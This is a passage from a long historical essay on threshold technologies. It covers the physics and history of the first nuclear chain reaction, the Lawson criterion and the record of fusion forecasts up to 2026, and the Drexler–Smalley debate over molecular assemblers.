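A bigger pile leaks less, but even an infinitely large one would have a k of only 1.07. If fission released 2.2 neutrons, the number Anderson and Fermi measured, and everything else stayed the same, an infinite pile would have a k of 0.97, and no amount of uranium and graphite would sustain a chain reaction. With the Paris figure of 3.5, k would be 1.55 and the reaction would be easy to start. Physicists in 1939 also lacked good values for the other factors, so they could not have done this calculation reliably. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), a history of experiments at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, says that the number of neutrons per fission has more effect than any other measured nuclear quantity on whether a chain reaction can sustain itself.

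The choice of moderator mattered too. In the spring of 1939 Anderson, Fermi and Szilard put uranium in water and found that it gave off more neutrons than it absorbed. They believed the mixture would sustain a chain reaction until the physicist George Placzek explained that water absorbs too many neutrons, and that with less water the uranium-238 would capture more of them before they slowed down. In July Szilard's calculations suggested that graphite would work much better. By the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi had shown that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to serve as a moderator.

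The exact value of k matters so much because each generation multiplies the last. After n generations, the number of neutrons is the starting number times kⁿ. For a million neutrons and 1,000 generations, this gives:

| k | Neutrons after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 43 |
| 1.00 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.01 | about 21 billion |

### Chicago Pile-1

On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Their reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide spaced through it. Its k was about 1.0006, so close to 1 that impurities could have prevented the reaction. The Nuclear Museum attributes the success partly to the physicists' work with graphite suppliers to deal with boron in the graphite, which absorbs neutrons very strongly.

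The team still did not know the number of neutrons per fission accurately. Mark Chadwick records that Fermi put it at 2.2 and in 1943 lowered it to 2.0, which was further from the truth, and that Los Alamos only reached a good value, 2.44, in June 1944. The pile worked anyway because its builders could measure how many neutrons uranium gave off for each one it absorbed, which combines two of the factors in k, and could test small piles before building the large one. They therefore did not have to calculate k from separate factors.

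The team could also estimate in advance which layer would make the pile critical. When k is below 1, a pile multiplies the neutrons from any steady source by 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The neutron count rose along this curve as the team added layers.

In such a pile, each generation of neutrons takes about a thousandth of a second. If every neutron came out at the moment of fission, a k of 1.0006 would double the power in just over a second, and a slightly higher k would soon leave an operator no time to react. But about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 come out later, as the fragments decay, after an average delay of roughly 13 seconds. Richard Roberts and colleagues in Washington had seen these *delayed neutrons* in early 1939. They are far too few to sustain a chain reaction alone.

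Delayed neutrons are enough to control a chain reaction. As long as k is below about 1.0065, the neutrons that appear immediately cannot keep the reaction going alone, so it can grow only as fast as the delayed ones arrive. They stretch the average generation to nearly a tenth of a second, and the power of Chicago Pile-1 then took about 100 seconds to double. The operators could stop the reaction by pushing in cadmium rods, which absorb neutrons. Szilard's 1934 mechanism did not include delayed neutrons, and nobody had reason to expect them before the discovery of fission.

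The pile produced about half a watt, so it showed only that the process was physically feasible. The United States exploded the first atomic bombs in 1945, and reactors were supplying electricity to public grids by the mid-1950s.

### Threshold mechanisms

A *threshold mechanism* is a process that dies out below a critical value and sustains itself above it. A nuclear chain reaction reaches that threshold at k = 1, where k is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. Flight also has a threshold, since a wing has to lift the machine's whole weight, but a slightly better wing lifts only slightly more, while a slight improvement to a reactor can turn a reaction too weak to be useful into one that grows until something stops it. Some writers on AI have compared k to the rate at which AI systems could improve their successors.

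Forecasts about such a mechanism are most easily wrong when the process is close to its threshold. Natural uranium in graphite was so close that an error of a few percent in one factor could reverse the answer. Pure uranium-235 is much further above the threshold, because it contains no uranium-238 to capture neutrons. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, then in Birmingham, were right that a uranium-235 bomb was possible, even though they calculated that it would need only 0.6 kilograms. According to Mark Chadwick, the true figure for a bare sphere is 46 kilograms, and the error came mainly from overestimating, by a factor of about eight, how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235.

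Their memorandum led the British government to set up a committee, whose members made better measurements. In October 1941 James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, told two American visitors that there was a 99 percent chance of an explosive reaction if someone could supply pure uranium-235. Fermi's estimate of ten percent was less than three years old. The two estimates are not quite comparable, because Fermi was thinking of natural uranium, while Chadwick took for granted the hardest part, separating the isotopes.

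Unlike Cayley, who could weigh a rook, Szilard had no natural example to study, although one did exist. In 1972 French analysts found slightly less uranium-235 than expected in uranium from the Oklo mine in Gabon, and investigators traced the shortage to chain reactions that had run in the ore about two billion years ago. Rutherford had argued that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it should have happened long ago, and at Oklo it had. Because uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238, it made up over 3 percent of natural uranium at that time, enough for ordinary groundwater to serve as the moderator. The mixture of natural uranium and water that failed at Columbia in 1939 would have worked two billion years ago.

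## Fusion power, proven in physics but not yet in practice

Light nuclei can also release energy by *fusing*, or joining together. In 1920 the chemist Francis Aston found that four hydrogen atoms weigh slightly more than one helium atom. The astronomer Arthur Eddington proposed that the Sun shines by turning hydrogen into helium and releasing the difference in mass as energy. In a lecture that August he added that people might one day control this energy "for the well-being of the human race—or for its suicide". He had no machine for doing so, so human use was still a wish, like Boyle's.

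Physicists objected that the Sun is too cool for fusion, because nuclei repel each other and hardly any move fast enough at that temperature to touch. In 1928 George Gamow removed the objection by using quantum mechanics to show that a particle can sometimes pass through a barrier it lacks the energy to get over. In 1934 Rutherford, Mark Oliphant and Paul Harteck fused nuclei of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, by firing one at another. Their beam wasted nearly all its energy, as Cockcroft and Walton's had.

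Heating the fuel avoids this waste. In a hot gas, nuclei that collide without fusing keep their energy and can collide again. The gas must be so hot that its atoms separate into nuclei and electrons, forming a *plasma*. A solid wall would cool the plasma, but a magnetic field can hold it because charged particles spiral around the field lines.

In May 1946 George Paget Thomson and Moses Blackman of Imperial College London filed a secret patent for a fusion reactor. A magnetic field would hold deuterium plasma inside a doughnut-shaped chamber while radio waves heated the plasma. Rudolf Peierls pointed out several problems, and nobody could yet calculate how fast the plasma would leak across the field.

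The Sun is a natural example of fusion power, but engineers cannot copy it. Its gravity holds the fuel in place, and its core gives off only a few hundred watts per cubic metre, about as much as a compost heap. A useful reactor has to release heat thousands of times faster from the same volume.

### Temperature, density and time

The easiest fusion reaction joins deuterium to tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. It produces a neutron with 14.1 million electronvolts of energy and a helium nucleus with 3.5 million. The neutron escapes, and a power station would use its energy to make steam. The helium nucleus is charged, so the magnetic field traps it, and its energy heats the remaining fuel.

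In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at Britain's Harwell laboratory, worked out what a fusion reactor would have to achieve. He measured success by the *fusion gain*, Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. Lawson thought a useful system needed a Q above 2. At a Q of 2, the plant would have three units of heat for each unit of energy it put in, and could just replace the energy it had used by turning a third of that heat into electricity.

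Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, extend Lawson's reasoning to plasma that heats itself. Suppose each cubic metre contains n nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium, at a temperature T. Physicists express T in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million °C. The fusion rate depends on how often nuclei meet, so heating by helium nuclei is n²/4 × R × E, where R measures how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature and E is the energy of one helium nucleus. The plasma holds 3nT of heat and loses it at a rate of 3nT/τ, where τ is the *energy confinement time*. Setting the heating equal to the loss and rearranging gives

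**n × T × τ = 12 × T² / (R × E)**

At 14 keV, or about 160 million °C, R is roughly 2.4 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second and E is 3,500 keV, which gives 2.8 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. Radiation losses raise this to about 2.9 × 10²¹. This is the *triple product* needed for *ignition*, the point at which the plasma keeps itself hot without outside heating. The conditions for reaching ignition are called the *Lawson criterion*. A Q of 1 requires a triple product about a sixth as large.

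A reactor designer can use denser fuel to shorten the time it must be confined. At 14 keV, a magnetic reactor whose fuel has 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, which is about 250,000 times thinner than air, has to hold its heat for two seconds. A laser can instead crush a fuel pellet to more than 10³¹ nuclei per cubic metre, and the fuel then has to stay together for only about a tenth of a billionth of a second.

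Higher density or longer confinement can't make up for too low a temperature. Below 4.3 keV, the plasma radiates more energy than the helium nuclei supply, however well it is insulated. Extra density doesn't help, because heating and radiation both grow with its square. Wurzel and Hsu's later update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025), gives the example of MagLIF, an American experiment that passed a triple product of 10²¹. That would be more than enough for a Q of 1 at a suitable temperature, but the fuel was only at 2.6 keV.

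Ignition is a threshold, like k = 1 in a chain reaction, but a magnetic reactor can be useful below it. Helium nuclei carry a fifth of the fusion energy, so at a Q of 20 they supply four times as much heat as the external heaters.

### The hydrogen bomb

Weapon designers ignited fusion fuel seventy years before anyone did so in a laboratory. In 1941 Fermi suggested to the physicist Edward Teller that a fission bomb might heat deuterium enough to make it fuse. Teller's design, known as the Super, would ignite liquid deuterium at one end of a container and let the fusion spread.

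In October 1949 scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission opposed building a hydrogen bomb, but thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. The next year Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett did calculations by hand for the proposed design, called the Super, and found that its deuterium would lose heat faster than fusion replaced it, and computer calculations gave the same result.

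Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller proposed compressing the fusion fuel before igniting it. Teller had earlier dismissed compression because he thought it would speed up energy gains and losses equally. The design worked in a test on 1 November 1952, which released about ten megatons, roughly 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

The advisers' forecast was therefore right, although the design they knew about was unworkable. Calculations had ruled out the Super but not the wider idea, much as measurements had ruled out beryllium. The bomb took only eleven years from Fermi's suggestion, partly because it was much easier to build than a power station. A fission bomb supplied the energy, the fuel had to hold together for just an instant, and the device had to work only once.

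### False neutrons and a Soviet surprise

Snodin and Kinniment suggest in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* that governments paid for early reactor research because they expected fusion to progress as fast as fission had and to matter as much militarily. They add that an early false report of success made several countries think a race had begun. They are not experts and offer this as speculation, but it fits the events. In 1951 Argentina claimed to have achieved controlled fusion, which nobody could reproduce, and fusion programmes elsewhere grew soon afterwards.

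ZETA, a large doughnut-shaped machine at Harwell in Britain, began running in August 1957 and soon gave off neutrons, as fusing deuterium should. When Harwell published the results in January 1958, Cockcroft, who now ran the laboratory, told reporters he was 90 percent certain that the neutrons came from fusion in hot plasma. Within months his colleagues found that the neutrons had more energy in one direction than in the other. In a uniformly hot plasma, nuclei collide from all sides, so the energies should match. Instabilities in ZETA had been accelerating a few nuclei like a beam. The neutrons did come from fusion, but they were little evidence of the plasma's temperature, and Harwell withdrew the claim in May.

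Most fusion machines of the 1950s and 1960s lost heat far too quickly. Wartime experiments had led David Bohm to a formula that predicted rapid plasma leakage, and many physicists feared it applied to every magnetic device. If it did, a practical reactor was probably out of reach.

In 1968 Lev Artsimovich reported that T-3, a machine in Moscow, had heated electrons to about 10 million °C and confined the plasma's energy many times longer than Bohm's formula predicted. T-3 was a *tokamak*, which combines magnetic coils around a doughnut-shaped chamber with a strong current through the plasma. The current twists the field lines, so particles that drift outwards on one part of their path drift back on another. Western physicists suspected that a few very fast electrons had distorted the Soviet readings. In 1969 a British team took a laser to Moscow and measured the temperature from the light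 the electrons scattered. The result confirmed the Soviet figure, and laboratories around the world switched to tokamaks.

The highest gain from a tokamak is still the 0.64 that the Joint European Torus (JET), in Oxfordshire, reached in 1997. JET later set records for total energy from one experiment, with 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023, but at lower gains of 0.33 and 0.37. Wurzel and Hsu explain that the gains were lower because those campaigns were designed to produce longer pulses and prepare for a larger machine.

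### Ignition by laser

In the 1960s John Nuckolls, at what is now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, proposed using lasers to compress and ignite a tiny pellet of fuel. He expected to need about 1,000 joules of laser light, according to the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). Ignition took two million joules. Nuckolls had worked with a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation, in which a pellet always collapses evenly, whereas real pellets buckle. Like Frisch and Peierls with their uranium bomb, he was right about the mechanism but greatly underestimated the quantity needed.

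Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The cylinder's inner walls give off X-rays, which blast away the outside of a peppercorn-sized capsule and drive the fuel inwards. NIF opened in 2009 and missed its target of achieving ignition by 2012. In 2015 government reviewers could not say whether NIF would ever achieve it (Thomas, 2022, *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal*). Many scientists thought the laser was too weak to overcome uneven implosions.

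In August 2021 a shot yielded 1.35 megajoules, far more than any before it, but attempts to repeat it yielded less. The team traced part of the shortfall to capsule defects that it had not known how to detect. It then made the capsule's diamond shell about 10 percent thicker and raised the laser's energy by a similar percentage. On 5 December 2022 a shot using 2.05 megajoules of laser light released 3.15 megajoules. It was the first controlled fusion experiment that released more energy than the laser delivered to the target.

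The highest yield since then is 8.6 megajoules, on 7 April 2025. The laser delivered 2.08 megajoules, for a gain of 4.13, according to the annual report of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, gives 2.05 megajoules and a gain of 4.2 for the same shot. The record still stood in April 2026, when *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) noted that magnetic fusion had not yet achieved ignition.

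### One shot, three energy accounts

The gain of 4.13 is the ratio of fusion energy to the energy in the laser light, but producing that light takes far more energy than it carries. NIF draws about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022). Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a laser fusion power station would need a gain of about 100, and *Driver at 10 MJ and 1 shot/30min for inertial confinement fusion* (2024) gives a range of 30 to 100.

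| Fusion energy divided by | December 2022 shot (3.15 MJ) | April 2025 shot (8.6 MJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Laser light delivered (2.05 and 2.08 MJ) | 1.54 | 4.13 |
| Electricity drawn (about 300 MJ) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Fusion energy a plant would need (100 times the laser light) | 0.015 | 0.04 |

NIF's laser uses 1980s technology, and its builders did not design it to save electricity, so the middle row is somewhat unfair to laser fusion. Suppose a modern laser turned 10 percent of its electricity into light. Delivering 2.08 megajoules would then take about 21 megajoules of electricity. If the plant converted 40 percent of its heat into electricity, it would get back

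0.4 × 2.08 × (gain + 1) megajoules,

counting the heat from the laser light as well as from fusion. With the record gain of 4.13, this is only 4.3 megajoules. The plant would break even at a gain of 24. At a gain of 100 it would recover 84 megajoules and have 63 to sell. Ten shots a second would make it a 630-megawatt power station, whereas in 2022 Budil was still asking how to fire such shots more than once a day.

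Wurzel and Hsu would reserve the name "Kitty Hawk moment" for an experiment that releases as much fusion energy as the electricity it draws. NIF releases about a thirtieth as much energy as it draws. *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025) puts the gain of the whole NIF facility at 0.016, which is about right for the shots of early 2024. It predicts a gain of 1.36 to 4.75 for a machine that Pacific Fusion plans but has not yet built.

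Magnetic fusion has a similar distance to go. Its heaters waste less electricity, so a Q of about 20 would probably be enough, roughly thirty times JET's best. Either kind of plant would also have to make its own tritium, which hardly exists in nature, and survive years of bombardment by neutrons.

NIF will not close the gap by itself. Its main purpose is to help maintain nuclear weapons without explosive tests. Debris has damaged its optics so much that its operators limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules. In February 2026 Brunton, NIF's director, expected to restore 2.05 megajoules that summer. If funded, a planned upgrade to 2.6 megajoules could yield more than 30 megajoules from 2032, a gain of about 12.

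### Promised dates

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. The prediction was literally correct, because a Los Alamos experiment produced a little fusion in hot plasma in 1958. But he also said that controlled fusion would solve the world's energy problems for good, which it has not done. He made the forecast before the ZETA experiment, and before physicists knew how many ways a plasma can escape confinement.

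| Year | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha: controlled fusion within two decades | No useful energy by 1975 |
| 1976 | US planners: a demonstration plant by about 1990, with maximum funding | Congress never provided the funding |
| 1980 | US law: a demonstration plant around 2000 | Nobody built one |
| 2006 | ITER's partners: first plasma in 2016 | Research now due to start in 2034 |
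| 2009 | NIF: ignition by 2012 | Ignition in December 2022 |
| 2021 | The company Helion: net electricity from its Polaris machine in 2024 | Polaris started up only around the end of 2024 |

These forecasts are a selection, and journalists are more likely to remember a badly wrong forecast than a cautious one. Still, all the errors are in the same direction.

Fusion researchers often blame the delay on a lack of money. The American plan of 1976 projected progress under several budgets. The largest led to a demonstration plant by about 1990, and the smallest never led to one. Spending rose for a few years and then fell below even the smallest budget. On this view, the planners made a conditional forecast, and the government didn't meet the condition. The record of tokamaks offers some support. Their best triple product rose by a factor of thousands between the late 1960s and the mid-1990s,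 while governments kept paying for larger machines. Nobody has since run a tokamak larger than JET on deuterium and tritium, and JET's gain from 1997 is still the tokamak record.

But the planners of 1976 also did not know that a tokamak plasma loses its heat faster when it is heated harder. Experimenters found this in the early 1980s, and more money alone would not have led to the discovery in time. A plant designed on the fastest schedule would probably have been too small. In 1982 a German team discovered a way of running a tokamak that roughly doubled the confinement time, and later designs depend on it.

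Lack of money explains NIF's delay even less well. NIF cost $3.5 billion and was ten years late because its laser and capsules were not good enough. Underfunding probably accounts for much of the delay in magnetic fusion since the 1990s, but the earliest forecasts failed mainly because nobody had yet encountered the obstacles.

In *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018), Brooks goes further, calling fusion "still barely closer to realization than it was when completely new". That was too harsh even then, given the gains in triple product, though it was fair about generating electricity. He also doubted that many people would still believe any particular predicted date. After the 2022 shot, Budil gave a range instead of a date, saying that "a few decades" of well-funded research might make it possible to build a laser power plant.

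### Where the main projects stand in late 2026

ITER is a giant tokamak that the European Union, China, Russia, the United States, Japan, South Korea and India are building in southern France. The ITER organization describes it as the key experimental step between today's research machines and future power plants. Its goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a ratio (Q) of 10, but it will not generate electricity. Under a schedule revised in 2024, experiments with deuterium and tritium are due to begin in 2039.

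Assembly is going well by that schedule. Workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that Europe has now finished its share of the vacuum vessel, the chamber that will hold the plasma. The seventh core section went in on 25 and 26 November. Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026), citing ITER's announcement of the 27th, adds that every large component for the core is on site and that the last two sections should be in place by the second quarter of 2027.

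Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building SPARC, a tokamak much smaller than ITER. SPARC's stated goal is a Q of at least 2. New superconductors give it more than twice ITER's magnetic field. The pressure a tokamak can hold rises with the square of the field, and fusion power rises with the square of the pressure, so doubling the field allows sixteen times the power from the same volume. SPARC's designers once hoped to run it in 2025. In January 2026 the company announced that it had installed the first of 18 main magnets and expected to switch the machine on in 2027.

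China's EAST tokamak, in Hefei, held a hot plasma for 1,066 seconds in January 2025. EAST does not use tritium, so this was a record for plasma control rather than for fusion energy. A successor, BEST, is under construction in the same city. Its builders plan to finish it in 2027 and then run it on deuterium and tritium.

Helion, based in Washington state, has the earliest date for selling electricity. It has promised to start supplying Microsoft in 2028, from a plant it began building in 2025. Its machines fire two rings of plasma at each other, squeeze them with magnets and recover electricity directly as the plasma pushes back against the field. Recovering energy this way can greatly reduce the gain required. By Wurzel and Hsu's formula, a plant that recovered 95 percent of its energy as electricity and returned it to the plasma with 90 percent efficiency could produce a surplus at a Q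 of 0.5. However, Helion wants to burn deuterium with helium-3, and igniting that mixture takes about 18 times the triple product needed for deuterium and tritium. In February 2026 the company announced that its Polaris prototype had reached 150 million °C and had fused deuterium and tritium.

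## Molecular assemblers, argued for by calculation

In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk in California, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", in which he said that no physical principle he knew of stopped people from arranging matter atom by atom. He suggested building progressively smaller machines to do it. An operator would use a pair of mechanical hands to build a quarter-size copy, use that copy to build a smaller one, and so on. Feynman did not explain how the smallest hands would make one atom bond to another.

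Cells already build proteins with every atom in its place. In *Molecular engineering*, Eric Drexler (1981) suggested that chemists could design new proteins as parts for molecular machines, which would then build better machines from tougher materials. Biochemists could not yet predict how natural proteins fold, which looked like a serious obstacle. Drexler argued that designers have an easier task because they can choose proteins whose folding is easy to predict. In 1988 he noted that protein design had made substantial progress compared with prediction.

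Drexler introduced the molecular assembler to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The later edition *Engines of Creation 2.0* opens with the example of coal and diamonds, which differ mainly in how their carbon atoms are arranged. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that investigated the idea as a possible source of catastrophic risk, lists very powerful computers, very stiff materials and fast assembly of large objects among the capabilities that advocates expect. In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis, Drexler worked out the physics of a factory that would fit on a desk. Its smallest devices would join molecules, and conveyors would carry the results to larger devices for assembly.

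An assembler's basic operation is *mechanosynthesis*, forming chemical bonds by mechanically moving reactive molecules into position. In a flask, molecules collide at random, and a chemist relies on some parts of them being more reactive than others. An assembler would hold a reactive group on the tip of an arm and press it against a chosen spot. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduces an example in which the arm pushes a reactive carbon group into a strained double bond, twists 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds holding the group to the tip, and pulls away to break the other.

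A machine could do this without being able to copy itself, but Drexler wanted copying because one arm produces so little. He expected arms to work at around a million steps a second. If each step added one carbon atom, a single arm would need about 1.6 billion years to build a gram of diamond. But if each machine could build another, fifty doublings would turn one arm into a quadrillion, and together they could build that gram in under a minute.

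According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a book by the assembler advocates Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, Drexler was lecturing about "replicating assemblers" by 1985. By 2003 he was describing factories that could make more factories, without free-roaming replicators. Both versions involve machines making more machines, so evidence that an arm can place molecules precisely supports only part of the proposal.

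### What known physics allows

Drexler could not build an assembler, so he tried to show by calculation that one was possible. *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) calls the method *exploratory engineering*. The engineer picks a design that is easy to analyse, even if a better one exists, and assumes pessimistic values for whatever is uncertain. If the design still works with a wide margin, known physics allows it, even if no one has the tools to make it.

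Drexler compared such work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik and calculations about chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. Spaceflight is the better comparison, because Tsiolkovsky could calculate a rocket's speed from quantities he already knew. A pile of natural uranium and graphite could sustain a chain reaction only by a thin margin, so nobody could have known it would work without new measurements.

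One early objection to molecular machines was that heat would shake them too much. A spring at temperature T stores, on average, k_BT/2 of energy in each direction of movement, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A spring of stiffness s, stretched by a distance x, stores sx²/2. Setting the two equal gives the typical thermal jitter:

**x = √(k_B × T / s)**

Suppose the arm has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, so that a billionth of a newton bends it by 0.1 nanometres (nm). At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the jitter is

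√(1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 / 10) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, or 0.02 nm.

A bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nm long, so the tip usually stays well within a bond length of its target. It occasionally misses by much more, and this can happen at each of the many steps in building a large product. The chance of a bad miss falls very quickly as the arm gets stiffer.

| Stiffness (N/m) | Typical jitter at 300 K | Chance of being more than half a bond length off in a given direction |
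|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 nm | 1 in 4,400 |
| 20 | 0.014 nm | 1 in 5 million |
| 40 | 0.010 nm | 1 in 6 trillion |

A designer can answer the objection about heat by specifying a thicker arm, which misses less often. The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, also works despite thermal motion, and Freitas and Merkle say that critics largely gave up the objection once people pointed this out.

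But the formula gives only the position of the tip, not whether a molecule in the right place will react as intended or which bond will break when the arm pulls away. The calculation also starts with a finished arm, but a stiff arm a few dozen nanometres long, with every atom in place, is the sort of object people would need an assembler to make.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering hollow carbon molecules, said that reading *Engines of Creation* had started his journey in nanotechnology. He became the best-known critic of Drexler's version of it. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), he wrote that Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive.

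Smalley's article makes two objections. The strength of a chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, so Smalley thought an assembler would have to control every one of them, with a separate manipulator for each. The reaction takes place in a region about one nanometre across, and the manipulators are made of atoms too, so they would not all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, is that an atom may bond to the manipulator carrying it and not come off in the right place.

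Drexler replied in an open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News printed in December 2003 with three more letters. He said he had never proposed fingers that hold individual atoms. An assembler would position whole molecules, and the atoms in a molecule stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Freitas and Merkle add that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other. They point out that Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had already done this with a microscope.

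These replies answer the fat fingers objection, at least as Smalley first put it. The sticky fingers objection is harder to dismiss by argument. Freitas and Merkle are right that even if some reactions fail, others may work, but someone still had to find reactions in which the right bond breaks.

In his first letter, Smalley extended the objection to larger building blocks, which contain more atoms to control. He accepted that enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, do precise chemistry without fingers. But he said enzymes work only in water, and that living things cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. He asked Drexler what would take the place of water in an assembler.

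Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes. He argued that molecular groups fixed near the reaction site could imitate the effects of a solvent. Holding the reactants in position would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart. He expected the steps to be as reliable as switching operations in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the reactants, the conditions or the intended product.

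Smalley's last letter contains his best argument. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, because the atoms have to move in a particular way along many dimensions at once and an arm controls only a few. He had seen no convincing evidence that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Drexler had calculations for some reactions but no experiments showing that they worked. Smalley went too far, though, when he treated the lack of a working strategy as an admission that the idea could not work.

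The New Atlantis (2004) concluded that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since *Nanosystems*. That was roughly true of the physics, but the lack of a refutation gave little reason to expect assemblers to work, because nobody had tested the chemistry.

### Is the ribosome a natural example?

Much of the argument was about what biology had already shown to be possible. A ribosome joins about twenty kinds of amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA. It makes a product with a definite arrangement of atoms and can help make more ribosomes. Freitas and Merkle therefore call it a molecular assembler that has neither "fat" nor "sticky" fingers.

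Smalley accepted that ribosomes work but thought they supported his side. They depend on water, and they make only chains, which then fold up by themselves. In *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, Posch (2026) also contrasts this with mechanosynthesis, which is meant to build three-dimensional structures directly. Amino acids also drift through the cell to the ribosome instead of being fetched by an arm, and the ribosome selects the right ones by how well their carriers match the RNA.

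Drexler used the example of enzymes and ribosomes in two ways, which did not help his case. In his open letter he wrote that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", need no fingers. Smalley took this to mean that an assembler would have something like an enzyme at the end of its arm. In his next letter Drexler said that the idea was inspired by biology but fundamentally mechanical.

The ribosome shows that molecular parts can carry out programmable construction, but nature has no known example of building diamond in a vacuum. Birds were similarly incomplete evidence for aircraft, because they showed that wings work but not that an engine could replace muscle. The ribosome is further from Drexler's assembler than a bird is from an aircraft, since both the materials and the way of bringing them together are different. Ribosomes also make about one mistake in every few thousand amino acids,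 which is accurate enough for a protein a few hundred amino acids long but far less reliable than Drexler expected assemblers to be.

### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review. Congress ordered a study in 2003, but the law specified "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules come together without anyone positioning them. Christine Peterson, who co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler to promote nanotechnology, told Nanotechnology Now that such a study made no sense, because nature and chemists use self-assembly all the time. She hoped the committee would infer from the legislative history that Congress had meant molecular manufacturing.

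In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Research Council committee considered whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision. It found that people could do theoretical calculations, but that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make. It also found that nobody could say which line of research was most likely to lead to such systems. The committee did not call them impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could test the theoretical models experimentally.

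In the summary that the Foresight Institute reproduces in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee judged self-assembly feasible for simple devices and materials. It noted that errors become more likely as products get more complex, and that nobody had demonstrated self-assembly of complex products.

This was a fair verdict on exploratory engineering. Calculations had refuted some objections, but the remaining questions were about error rates, which nobody had measured.

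### From xenon atoms to carbon chains

By then physicists had been moving single atoms for more than fifteen years. A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) holds a fine tip about a nanometre above a surface and measures the small current that crosses the gap. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used one to drag 35 xenon atoms across cold nickel and spell the company's name. The xenon only rested on the metal, so they did not have to make or break any strong bonds.

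Other groups soon worked with stronger bonds. They knocked hydrogen atoms off silicon with electrons from the tip and let other molecules attach to the bare spots, which led to transistors based on a single atom. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues write in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) that the remaining weakness is that the new molecules arrive as a gas and land facing in random directions. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues carried out every step of a reaction between two molecules on copper with a tip. In 2003, the year of the Drexler and Smalley letters, a Japanese team removed and replaced single silicon atoms by mechanical contact alone.

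Meanwhile, chemists used DNA to make machines that had no arms. Ned Seeman worked on DNA structures for about twenty years, largely alone. In the 2000s, better methods let researchers build DNA "walkers", which step along a track, and DNA origami, in which short strands fold a long one into a chosen shape. Snodin and Kinniment judge that DNA nanotechnology became an established field in about 2001 and that atomically precise manufacturing never did. Drexler and Pamlin show a self-assembled structure of about half a million atoms, far more than anyone has placed one by one with a microscope. But such structures are soft, and self-assembly works only with molecules that bind selectively to each other.

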